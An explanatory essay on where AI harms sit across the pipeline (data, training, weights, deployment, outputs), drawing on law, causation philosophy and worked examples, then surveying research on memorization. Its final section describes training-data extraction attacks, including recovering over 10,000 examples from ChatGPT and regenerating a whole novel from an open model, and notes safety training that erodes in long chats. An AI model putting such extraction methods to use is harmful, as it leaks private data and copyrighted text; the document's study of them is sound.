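# Where in the AI pipeline a harm is located, and why it matters

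## The stages of an AI system and who controls each

An AI pipeline is the series of steps through which companies turn raw data into a system that people can use. It has five main stages. A company collects data, trains a model on it, and stores or publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Someone then deploys the model for a particular purpose, and the model produces outputs, such as answers, images or scores.

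People who write AI law, audit AI systems or try to make them safer often have to decide which of these stages a harm belongs to. If a chatbot prints a stranger's home address, one person might argue that the developer should never have collected the address, and another that collecting it was fine but the developer should have blocked the answer. Who is right determines what needs fixing and sometimes which company has to fix it.

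Other sources divide the pipeline differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six stages, splitting both training and deployment in two and adding a final stage for monitoring and updates. *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), ends its list with the model's retirement. Neither list has a separate stage for the weights, probably because weights are an object rather than an activity. But a company can sell or publish the weights, or have them stolen, long after training ends, so it makes sense to consider them separately.

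### Three organizations and one hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a language model on web pages. A second company, which sells hiring software, adapts the model to read résumés. An employer buys the software and uses it to rank job applicants.

The developer trains the model. The employer is the deployer, which uses the model on others. The user is the recruiter who operates the system. The applicant has none of these roles, though the system affects the applicant most. Data collection is the furthest upstream, and stages closer to the output and the applicant are further downstream.

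The software vendor in the middle is harder to classify. The EU's AI Act (definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page) calls a developer a "provider" and the vendor a "downstream provider", because the vendor builds a system around a model. The vendor does not automatically take over the developer's duties for the model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of that model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Few hiring vendors would come near that. The Commission's guidelines on this point do not bind the courts.

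### Data collection

The developer starts by gathering text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of web pages, and developers add sources such as code repositories and digitized books, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, explains. The developer's staff then filter the collection. They delete duplicates and drop harmful material, and they can also use this step to take out private information, copyrighted works or dangerous knowledge. They end up with a dataset that may be trillions of tokens long. (A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one.)

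The developer holds the dataset, and outsiders usually learn little about it. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, the first and largest part of training. The 14 releases that came with substantial access to code and data met 16.07 criteria on average, while the 27 that included little besides the weights met 5.19, though some of that gap follows from how the two groups were defined. Only five of the 27 adequately explained how the developer had acquired its data, and none adequately described which subject areas the data covered. Naming Common Crawl as a source doesn't help much, because outsiders don't know which pages the developer kept. Someone who wrote a page in Common Crawl usually can't find out whether it is in the dataset.

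### Training

A model is a very large formula, and before training its weights are more or less random. During pretraining, the developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every token that could come next. The software then computes an error, called the loss, from the probability $p$ that the model gave the token that actually came next. The loss is $-\ln p$. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If it gave 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

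The software then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, the fraction measures how the loss $L$ changes as each weight changes, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The developer repeats this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text. The developer usually trains it further to answer questions helpfully, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer.

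The next stage is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The hiring vendor might use 50,000 old résumés, each labeled with whether a recruiter invited the person to interview. This is a second round of data collection by a different company, and the developer may never look at the data.

The vendor can fine-tune a model in two ways. Brookings' *A typology of the machine learning value chain* describes one in which the vendor gets the model itself and can change or test it however it likes. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats the other as joint production, in which the vendor supplies its data and the developer supplies the model and the computers. The vendor then owns a customized service but may never hold the weights.

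Besides the weights, training produces a record made up of the code, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An investigator would want all of it, but developers mostly don't release it. None of the 27 open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for access to training code. Some developers release more. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a language model released with checkpoints from every major training stage, the code, and the mixtures of data used.

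### Weights

With closed weights, the developer keeps the finished file and sells access to the model, often through an API, a connection over which other companies' software can send requests. Those companies can do little more than submit inputs and read outputs. With open weights, the developer publishes the file so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer can't then recall the file, and the people who download it can remove safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors them. If the hiring vendor built on open weights, the developer might not know that the vendor exists.

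Open weights also don't let anyone read what the model learned. In a database, each record has an address. A clerk can look up one person, see everything the company holds on that person, and delete it. A weights file has no such entries. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains, the weights encode information about the training data without storing separate copies of it in identifiable places. The update rule above shows why: every stretch of text changes the same set of numbers, and each later stretch changes them again. (Some passages do survive closely enough for the model to reproduce them, which researchers call memorization.)

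Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested how far language models differ from a database that stores each fact in one place. At 105 points in one model's training, they asked it for 230 simple facts, such as countries' capitals, in six formats, including an open question, a multiple-choice question and a statement to mark true or false. If the model stored each fact in one place, then once it could produce a fact in one format, it should have been able to produce it in any other format it had already learned. It failed to do so in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test.

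In a second experiment, on other models, the same researchers looked for the internal components behind each fact in each format. In one set of tests, switching off the components for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but cut accuracy on the same fact in other formats by at most 8%. So a fact does have something like a location, but it can have several. The researchers could find these locations only because they already knew which fact to look for, so their method is little help to someone who opens the file hoping to list every person the web pages mentioned.

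Fine-tuning makes this worse. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the way AI components mix to a blended soup. Different combinations of data and training can produce models that behave the same way, so a model's behavior alone doesn't reveal which combination produced it. If the hiring model marks down people with gaps in their careers, its weights won't reveal whether it learned that from the web pages or from the old résumés. Researchers have methods for tracing a model's behavior to particular training examples, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends them for studying how harmful behavior emerges. But these methods require the training data as well as the weights.

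### Deployment

Deployment is the decision to offer a model for a particular use, to certain users, with certain safeguards. To make a product, the vendor usually has to combine the model with other software, and the combination is called an AI system. For instance, ChatGPT is a system that combines a model, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface and web access.

Two of the added parts matter a great deal for locating harms. One is the filter, software that checks the model's inputs or outputs. The vendor might install an input filter that removes dates of birth from résumés, and an output filter that blocks any assessment mentioning pregnancy. A filter doesn't change the weights, so the model can still do whatever the filter blocks, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the filter.

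The other is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question comes in so that the model can use them as well as its weights. The hiring system might fetch the job description and the applicant's earlier applications from the employer's files. These documents sit in an ordinary database, so the employer can read, correct and delete them. If the system reports that an applicant was once fired, the employer should first check whether the claim came from a retrieved file. If it did, correcting the file will probably fix the problem, but a claim that came from the weights has no entry to correct.

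The employer adds its own settings, such as a rule that only the 20 highest-ranked applicants get an interview. The result of this stage is a running service. If the model's weights are closed, the service may be spread over three organizations, with the weights on the developer's servers, the filters on the vendor's, and the interview rule in the employer's account. These parts can change separately. When the developer updates its model, the vendor's software may start to rank people differently, and Hopkins and colleagues point out that a downstream company can't always undo such a change.

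### Outputs

An applicant sends in a résumé, and the system scores it 61 out of 100, ranking the applicant 34th out of 200. The recruiter interviews only the top 20, so the applicant loses the chance of an interview at the output stage, when the system produces the score.

The employer has the score and, if logging was on, a record of which version of the system produced it, while the applicant gets a rejection email. In the AI Act's terms, the résumé is "input data" because the system used it to produce an output, while the web pages and the old résumés are "training data". If the vendor uses this year's résumés and hiring decisions to fine-tune next year's model, those résumés become training data too, and any mistake in the rankings goes back into the pipeline at the training stage.

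### What each party can't see

Each time the product changes hands, the next company gets something that works and loses most of the history behind it. In the hiring case, with closed weights, the parties would typically stand like this:

| Party | Has | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The web dataset, the training record, the weights | The applicants, the employer's settings, the hiring decisions |
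| Vendor | The old résumés, the filters | The web dataset, most of what the employer does with the scores |
| Employer | The applicants' résumés, the scores, the interview rule | Either training dataset, the weights |
| Applicant | Their own résumé and a rejection | The score, the interview rule, often the fact that software ranked them |

Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed the research and law on AI hiring and concluded that nobody in the supply chain can see all of it. They think this would be true even if every party cooperated fully. That seems too strong, since full cooperation could include giving one auditor the data, the weights and the employer's records. In practice, vendors treat their algorithms as trade secrets and auditors get limited access, so the claim about full cooperation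 is rarely tested.

Public disclosure is weakest at the same stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal and found them most secretive about their training data and computing power, at one end of the pipeline, and about how people use their models, at the other. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria and added companies between the two years, which may explain part of the drop, but most of the companies it scored in both years did worse.

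The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models what the model is for and what kind of data went into it, with exemptions for some open-source models. Developers owe this duty to the vendor, not to the employer. Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that employers also need a way to report problems to suppliers, because an employer that notices a problem often can't fix it but the supplier can.

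Who controls each stage depends largely on how the companies split the work. Brookings describes software for setting college tuition in which the vendor supplies the training code and each college supplies its own data. The vendor never sees the data or the finished model, and the college usually can't see the code, so neither can examine the whole system. By contrast, a company that builds a model for its own use controls every stage. Real supply chains are usually more complicated than the one in the hiring tool example. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) found about 9,700 organizations in public documents about the AI industry and describe the links between them as a network in which one firm often plays several roles.

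### The question

Suppose the hiring tool keeps ranking women below equally qualified men. The cause could lie in the web pages, the old résumés or the employer's interview rule, and a different organization controls each. A novelist could make a copyright complaint about the developer copying a book, the weights retaining any of it, or an output repeating a chapter. A person whose old address appears in an answer could complain that the developer collected it, that the model kept it, or that the system revealed it. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer could have reduced the risk by leaving the chemistry out of the training data, keeping the weights closed, or using a filter. At which stage should each harm be located, and how does that choice affect who has to act, what they can repair, what an auditor can check and whom the injured person can sue?

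## What it means to locate a harm at one stage

Two people can disagree about where a harm belongs because they are asking different questions. The point of origin is the stage whose choices brought the harm about. The point of wrong is the stage at which somebody broke a legal duty. The point of injury is the stage at which somebody ends up worse off, and the point of control is the stage at which somebody could prevent the harm most cheaply or reliably.

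Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot. The developer trained the model on web pages that list an old dose for a children's painkiller, twice what doctors now recommend. The law requires a pharmacist to approve any advice about doses, but the chain skipped that step to save money. A parent asks the chatbot for the dose, gets the old one and gives it to a child, who falls ill.

The point of origin is data collection, where the old dose got in. The point of wrong is deployment, because leaving out the pharmacist broke a rule and collecting outdated web pages did not. The point of injury is the output or, strictly, the moment just after it, when the parent acts on the answer. The point of control might be training, because the developer could train the model once to send people to the label for doses, and every business that uses the model would benefit. So a newspaper that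 blames bad data, a regulator that fines the pharmacy and an engineer who wants to retrain the model could all be right.

Sometimes one of the four is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that someone who trespasses on another's land or breaks a contract may be liable even if nobody suffers tangible harm. Similarly, a developer might fail to keep legally required records and hurt nobody. An injury can also happen without a wrong. The child would be just as ill if the chain had followed every rule and the pharmacist had made a reasonable mistake.

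A lawyer can often find the point of wrong by reading the law, and a doctor can examine the child. The point of origin is harder to settle because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it.

### Why the point of origin is partly a choice

The argument that it is partly a choice has three steps:

1. Every AI harm has many necessary conditions.
2. Several stages therefore pass the test "remove this stage and the harm vanishes".
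3. So anyone who picks out one stage as the cause has to rely on something besides that test, such as norms or purposes.

Lawyers call the test in the second step the but-for test. The child would not have fallen ill but for the old web pages. The same is true of the training, the chain's decision to offer the chatbot, the answer itself, and the electricity supply. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee make the same point about sending an email, which depends on the author pressing "send" but also on the oxygen in the room and the Big Bang.

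People pick out one cause of a harm even when several were necessary. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) describes the two main principles that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found in how people do this. The first is abnormality. When a house burns down, people blame a short circuit and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. But if the fire breaks out in a laboratory where the staff normally keep oxygen out, people might well blame the oxygen. The second is choice. If somebody freely and deliberately brings about a result, people treat that act as the cause, even if the act was quite likely.

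In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Hitchcock and Knobe offer an explanation of why people do this. They report an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, though both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant, although the problem would not have happened if either had not taken a pen. Only 18 students took part, but Bebb and Beebee list many later studies with the same pattern and rate it among the most robust findings in experimental philosophy.

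Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is useful because people call something a cause when it would be a good thing to change. It makes more sense for a student who fails a test to think "I would have passed if I had drunk less the night before" than "I would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher". Similarly, it is better to make professors follow the rule than to stop assistants from taking pens they are entitled to.

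The order of events also affects whom people name as the cause. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) describes two employees, Alice and Zoe, whose computer sends a stray email if both are logged in at once. Neither knows this. When they logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of participants said both caused the email. When one logged in after the other, about 44% named only the later one. But when Zoe logged in first and broke a company rule by doing so, 62.7% named only Zoe, although the rule was about keeping someone free to answer the phone, not email.

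If people judge AI in the same way, they will tend to blame the deployer, who acts last, unless the developer has broken a rule. This is a guess, because an office computer is much simpler than an AI supply chain. People also seem to judge future events this way. In the four experiments in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, participants more often picked a rule-breaker than a rule-follower as the cause of something that had not happened yet. Lawmakers have to make this kind of judgment.

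A new rule can therefore move the apparent origin of a harm. If every developer trains on outdated medical pages, the old dose looks like a background condition and the missing pharmacist stands out. If the law required developers to remove such pages, the developer's failure would stand out as well, although the events would be the same. This means it is partly circular to argue, as people often do, that the law should put a duty on a stage because the harm originates there. The harm may seem to originate there only because of a duty that people already accept.

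### Where the argument is weaker

The first two steps fail for harms that require only one stage. Suppose a developer's employee steals medical records to use as training data. The patients have lost their privacy even if the company never trains a model, so nobody has to choose among the stages to locate the harm.

A similar case involved Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that built its database by scraping billions of images from sites such as Facebook. According to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a lawsuit alleged that the scraping itself broke an Illinois law on biometric data and privacy laws in other states, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement. It's less clear that scraping a public photo injures someone before anybody searches for them, but the alleged wrong was complete at collection. If a model later reveals a stolen record to a stranger,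 that is a further harm, and the argument does apply to it because it takes several stages to produce.

The but-for test also fails when a cause has a substitute. If two hunters shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal, neither shot was necessary, yet both hunters are clearly responsible. Many AI cases are similar. A thousand web pages may repeat the old dose, so removing any one of them changes nothing. If the developer had refused to supply the pharmacy, the chain might have bought a rival's model with the same flaw. Some legal theorists use a looser test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. Any of the thousand pages could then count as a cause, as part of a group just large enough to teach the model the old dose. Because the looser test admits more causes, it increases the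 need to choose among them.

The step from "several stages pass" to "picking one relies on norms or purposes" is the most disputed. *Causation Outside the Law* describes Hart and Honoré as holding that the line between a cause and a mere condition is often a matter of fact, not legal policy. Other legal scholars, including Jane Stapleton and Richard Wright, think judges who appeal to common sense about causes are really making policy. Summers quotes Stapleton calling such appeals "an empty slogan".

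Measuring how much each factor contributed lets us avoid norms when several sources add up, as when three factories pollute one river. It doesn't help in the pharmacy case, where each condition was necessary for the harm, so it makes no sense to say that the web pages caused 60% of it and the missing pharmacist 40%.

But choosing a cause isn't arbitrary. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward argues that these judgments follow regular patterns and often serve sensible goals, such as finding the best thing to change. Woodward also denies that the influence of norms on them makes causal claims in general subjective. This seems right. The choice is only partly open, because the facts determine which stages are candidates. Anyone who names one stage as the origin should be able to explain the purpose, whether to assign blame, repair the damage or prevent the next case.

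### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

If the purpose is prevention, a well-known rule is to choose the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed this rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), treating that party, the "cheapest cost avoider", as the one who caused the accident. If it has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to prevent them whenever prevention costs less than the harm, and the total cost to society falls.

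The rule can be difficult to apply. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine an AI system that produces plausible but false medical information, which a user relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful. The deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the information could have labeled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions would have been cheapest.

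They suggest some starting points. For unpredictable failures, such as a model making things up, developers and deployers are probably best placed to act. For deliberate misuse, the user may be best placed. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest that the law could let victims recover full damages from any company in the chain, so that every company has a reason to prevent it.

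They also argue that measures are blunter the further upstream they apply. A model that writes phishing emails uses the same ability to write marketing copy, and its developer usually can't tell which one a given customer wants. A deployer knows more about its users and can forbid one use while allowing the rest. The price is that somebody then has to watch those uses, and many deployers lack the money or the motive to do it. (This is also an argument about whether to regulate models or uses, which matters most for dangerous capabilities.)

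In a hypothetical case, people use one model 1,000 times, and 20 of those uses cause harm. The developer could change the model so that it avoids the subject, which would stop 90% of the harm, or 18 cases, but make the other 980 uses worse. Alternatively, each deployer could add its own check, which stops 95% of the harm where it is used. If deployers responsible for 60% of the uses add the check, it stops 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of the harm, or 11.4 cases on average.

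| Fix | Harms stopped | Harms left | Good uses made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | 18 | 2 | 980 |
| Deployers' check, 60% adoption | 11.4 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Deployers' check, 95% adoption | 18.05 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Both, 60% adoption | 19.14 | 0.86 | 980 |

The change to the model stops 6.6 more harms than the deployers' check at 60% adoption. Let $H$ be the cost of one harm and $d$ the loss on each good use. Setting aside what the fixes themselves cost, the change to the model is better when

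$$6.6\,H > 980\,d, \quad \text{or} \quad d < 0.0067\,H$$

If each harm costs $1,000, the developer should change the model only if doing so costs each good user less than about $6.73. If each harm costs $100,000, the limit is about $673, and changing the model is almost certainly worth it. The case for an upstream fix is therefore stronger when the harm is severe, even if the fix also affects good users.

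Adoption matters as much as severity. At 95% adoption, the deployers' check stops slightly more harm than the change to the model and spoils nothing, so a regulator that could enforce the check wouldn't need to require that change. But there are far fewer developers than deployers, so rules for developers are easier to enforce.

The example makes deployers' checks look better than they would be in practice. It ignores the good uses that real checks also block. It also assumes that harmful uses are spread evenly across deployers, when careless deployers are probably less likely to add the check and more likely to have harmful users. If the deployers who skip the check account for 15 of the 20 harms, the check stops only 95% of the other five, or 4.75.

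### The problem of many hands

In practice nobody has these numbers, and each company can argue that another one could have acted more cheaply. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it's hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. In 2022 A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and two co-authors extended it to machine learning, where developers routinely build on datasets and models that other people made.

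The problem is still common. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. They report that organizations routinely deploy these models without naming anyone accountable, recording how each output was produced, or setting out a way to correct mistakes. They also found that people who call for human oversight often don't specify who should review the outputs, on what evidence, or with what power to overrule the system. In the pharmacy case the law specified this, which is why the point of wrong was easy to find.

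When many people are involved, it is hard to find the responsible person, but that doesn't mean nobody is responsible. If five people each skip a check that would have caught the old dose, all five have failed. The more practical danger is that each skips it because they expect someone else to do it.

### The objection that harms sit in no single part

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the right stage. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research center at Columbia University, argues that most AI policy examines one component at a time, usually the model, while harms come from the way components, people and institutions interact. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, when levees broke in New Orleans and the government later built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But the storm, the levees, weakened public services and other crumbling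 infrastructure together caused nearly 1,400 deaths, so better levees address only part of the problem.

This way of thinking, called sociotechnical, is older than AI. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace it to British researchers who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output, but the gains disappeared because the machines had broken up the small teams in which the miners worked, competed and took pride. Someone who inspected only the machines, or interviewed only the miners, would have missed the cause.

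Much of this applies to the pharmacy example. The old web page would be harmless in an archive, and a chatbot that repeated it would be useful to a historian of medicine. They became dangerous in combination with a worried parent and no pharmacist. So it's misleading to say that the harm was "in" the data, even though the wrong number came from there. Similarly, a model that passes every safety test can still cause harm under some conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of chatbots whose safety training wears off during very long conversations, which a test of single answers wouldn't reveal.

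However, duties still have to fall on someone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, modern law holds only people and bodies such as companies and states responsible, so a court can't order an interaction to change. The Knight essay also assigns duties to particular actors. It recommends that deployers assess their specific uses of AI and that governments require or encourage companies to bring in outside experts. Chen and Metcalf think the sociotechnical view increases developers' responsibility, because developers can no longer say their responsibility ends when they release the product.

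A study of the whole system can also produce a list of duties. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted a method that safety engineers use for complex machinery. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they get. Next, the analyst looks for control actions that could lead to a loss, including failures to act, and for what could cause them. In the pharmacy, one such action would be "the chain releases a dose that no pharmacist has approved". Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three AI systems, including one that predicts sepsis in premature babies, and found that it let them trace harms to the people who could reduce them. They didn't test whether using the method made anyone safer.

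The objection is therefore a strong argument against naming a single origin for a harm, but a much weaker one against looking for points where the harm can be controlled, as long as one accepts that there may be several.

### A hard example: sexual images of real people

Suppose a student uploads an ordinary photo of a classmate to an app, which uses AI to produce a realistic nude image. The student then posts the nude image online.

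The pipeline begins with the images a developer uses to train an image model. Some may be real intimate images posted without consent. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats their presence in the dataset as a privacy harm of its own. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies to source their data responsibly and to remove nude images from some models' training data. The essay argues that the companies that assemble datasets are better placed to do this than model developers, because they choose the sources and one clean dataset serves every model trained on it. They could check their images against databases run by groups that work with victims, such as StopNCII.

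But removing those images wouldn't protect the classmate, whose photo came from the student and was never in the dataset. Removing all nude images might do so by making the model worse at producing nudity, but it would also make the model worse for artists, which is the tradeoff in the table above. The developers of the leading models have promised to test whether their models produce such images.

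The app is different because it has almost no good uses, so society loses very little from even a blunt ban. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which is part of the AI Act, has applied since December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced that month. It also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. EU law therefore places a wrong at the deployment stage.

For the image itself, the student is the cause under Hart and Honoré's choice principle, because the student acted freely and meant to produce exactly this result. Curl and Rozenshtein also start with the user in cases of deliberate misuse. But users are numerous and often anonymous, so the person most to blame may be the hardest to stop. People could also disagree about when the injury begins. The Knight essay counts making the image as a harm in itself, while someone else might say the injury begins when other people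 see it.

The last step, circulation, comes after the output and so lies outside the AI pipeline. The main US federal law at this step is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets people who knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them when a victim gives notice. Curl and Rozenshtein write that the Act also lets victims sue, but the Knight essay attributes the federal right to sue over such images to a separate 2022 law. Nearly all US states have their own laws against sexual deepfakes. Other companies can also act at this step. Payment firms have promised to help limit payments to businesses that produce these images, and Microsoft has promised to test removing reported ones from its search results.

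So for the same picture, the point of wrong can be the app in Europe and publication under US federal law. Each approach partly covers a gap in the other. An app ban does little against someone who downloads an image model with open weights, alters it and runs it at home, but the Take It Down Act still applies if that person posts the result. If they keep the image private, neither law clearly applies, although they have used the classmate's likeness in a way that would count as abuse on the Knight essay's account.

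## What a trained model keeps of its training data

A novelist's complaint that a model's weights retain a book is partly a testable factual claim. If the weights retain nothing of the book, the novelist can still object that the developer copied it for training, but has no complaint about the weights. If they retain nearly all of it, everyone who downloads the weights may also be getting the book. Researchers mostly find out what a model retains by testing what it can produce, because a weights file has no entries to look up.

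### Memorization, extraction and verbatim output

Memorization is a property of the weights. A model has memorized a passage if training on it made the model assign it an unusually high probability. Extraction happens at the output stage, when somebody prompts the model and gets a memorized passage back. A verbatim output is any output that matches an existing text word for word, whether or not the model memorized that text.

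A model can output a passage verbatim without having memorized it, most easily when a user pastes the passage into a chatbot and asks for it back. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with the open model OLMo 2, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. The model repeated both sets equally often.

Short passages can also match because they are predictable. The same researchers gave a version of OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of passages written after its training data ended, which it can't have memorized. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore only predictability. When they required 50 correct tokens, the rates fell to 0.74%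 and at most 0.04%. This is why researchers usually look for matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

A model can also memorize a passage that nobody manages to extract, perhaps because nobody tries the right prompt, the developer trained the model to refuse, or a filter blocks the text. A successful extraction is good evidence of memorization if researchers have ruled out that the model could have predicted the text without memorizing it, but a failed one shows only that a particular method didn't work.

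### The chance of producing a passage

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. So whether it will reproduce a passage is a matter of degree. Let $q$ be the chance that the model, given a certain prompt, continues with one exact passage of $k$ tokens:

$$q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_k$$

Here $q_1$ is the probability the model gives to the passage's first token, $q_2$ the probability it gives to the second token after producing the first, and so on. If a three-token passage has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, then $q$ is 0.36.

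These products shrink quickly. For a 50-token passage, $q$ is about 0.5% if every token has a probability of 0.9, and about $7 \times 10^{-27}$ if every token has a probability of 0.3. Even a $q$ of 0.1% is therefore remarkable, because the model must have given the right token a probability of about 87% on average across the passage.

Someone who fails once can try again. The chance of missing the passage on one try is $1 - q$, so the chance of missing it on all of $n$ independent tries is $(1 - q)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is

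$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If $q = 0.0001$, 100 tries give about a 1% chance, and it would take almost 30,000 tries to reach 95%. One user would probably never see the second passage, but if a million people sent the same prompt, about 100 of them would.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) proposed this way of counting in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* because the standard test missed some memorized passages. In that test, researchers give the model the start of a training passage, have it pick the most likely token at every step, and check whether the result matches the rest. In one case, an open model called Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right this way, but it ranked the correct 37th token second, so the output diverged from the passage and the test recorded a failure. With ordinary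 random sampling, the model produced the passage 16.2% of the time.

Exact matching also misses near-copies, such as a passage with one changed comma, which are still copies for most purposes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of near-identical versions. For a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text, and including two close variants raised the total to at least 35.8%. Some passages had no chance of an exact match but more than an 85% chance of a close one.

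### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Large language models can repeat passages of their training data word for word, even when they predict that data only slightly better than new text on average. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose average loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on other text. The researchers had the model generate a lot of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were word-for-word training data, including one that gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Many researchers at the time took such a small gap in loss as a sign that a model would leak very little, but the memorized passages were too small a part of the training data to change the average much.

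Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, repeated the attack on nine open models whose training data was public. They generated a billion tokens from each model and searched the training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorized text, and each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of different memorized sequences. They concluded that earlier attacks had extracted much more training data than anyone realized, because researchers without the dataset couldn't recognize it.

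Researchers tested the model then behind ChatGPT. In ordinary use it seemed to emit almost no training data, but they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200. The training that made it a polite assistant had hidden the memorized data without removing it.

### Two hundred books

These studies measured memorization across a whole dataset, which shows little about any single book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured it book by book. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. From each book they took a 100-token passage, used the first 50 tokens as the prompt, and calculated $q$ for the other 50. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book.

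They could then work out how much of a book lies in passages with $q$ above a given level. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its Llama models. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | $q$ at least 1% | $q$ at least 10% | $q$ at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
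| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorized little of most of the 200 books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Only half of the books were a random sample, and the researchers picked the rest, including many popular books that they expected models to memorize. Unlike most models, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that the researchers could regenerate the whole 304-page book from part of its first line. They kept feeding the model's output back to it and added only chapter headings. The result was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

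Toni Morrison's *Beloved* falls in between, and shows that a test with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorized. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of the book from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

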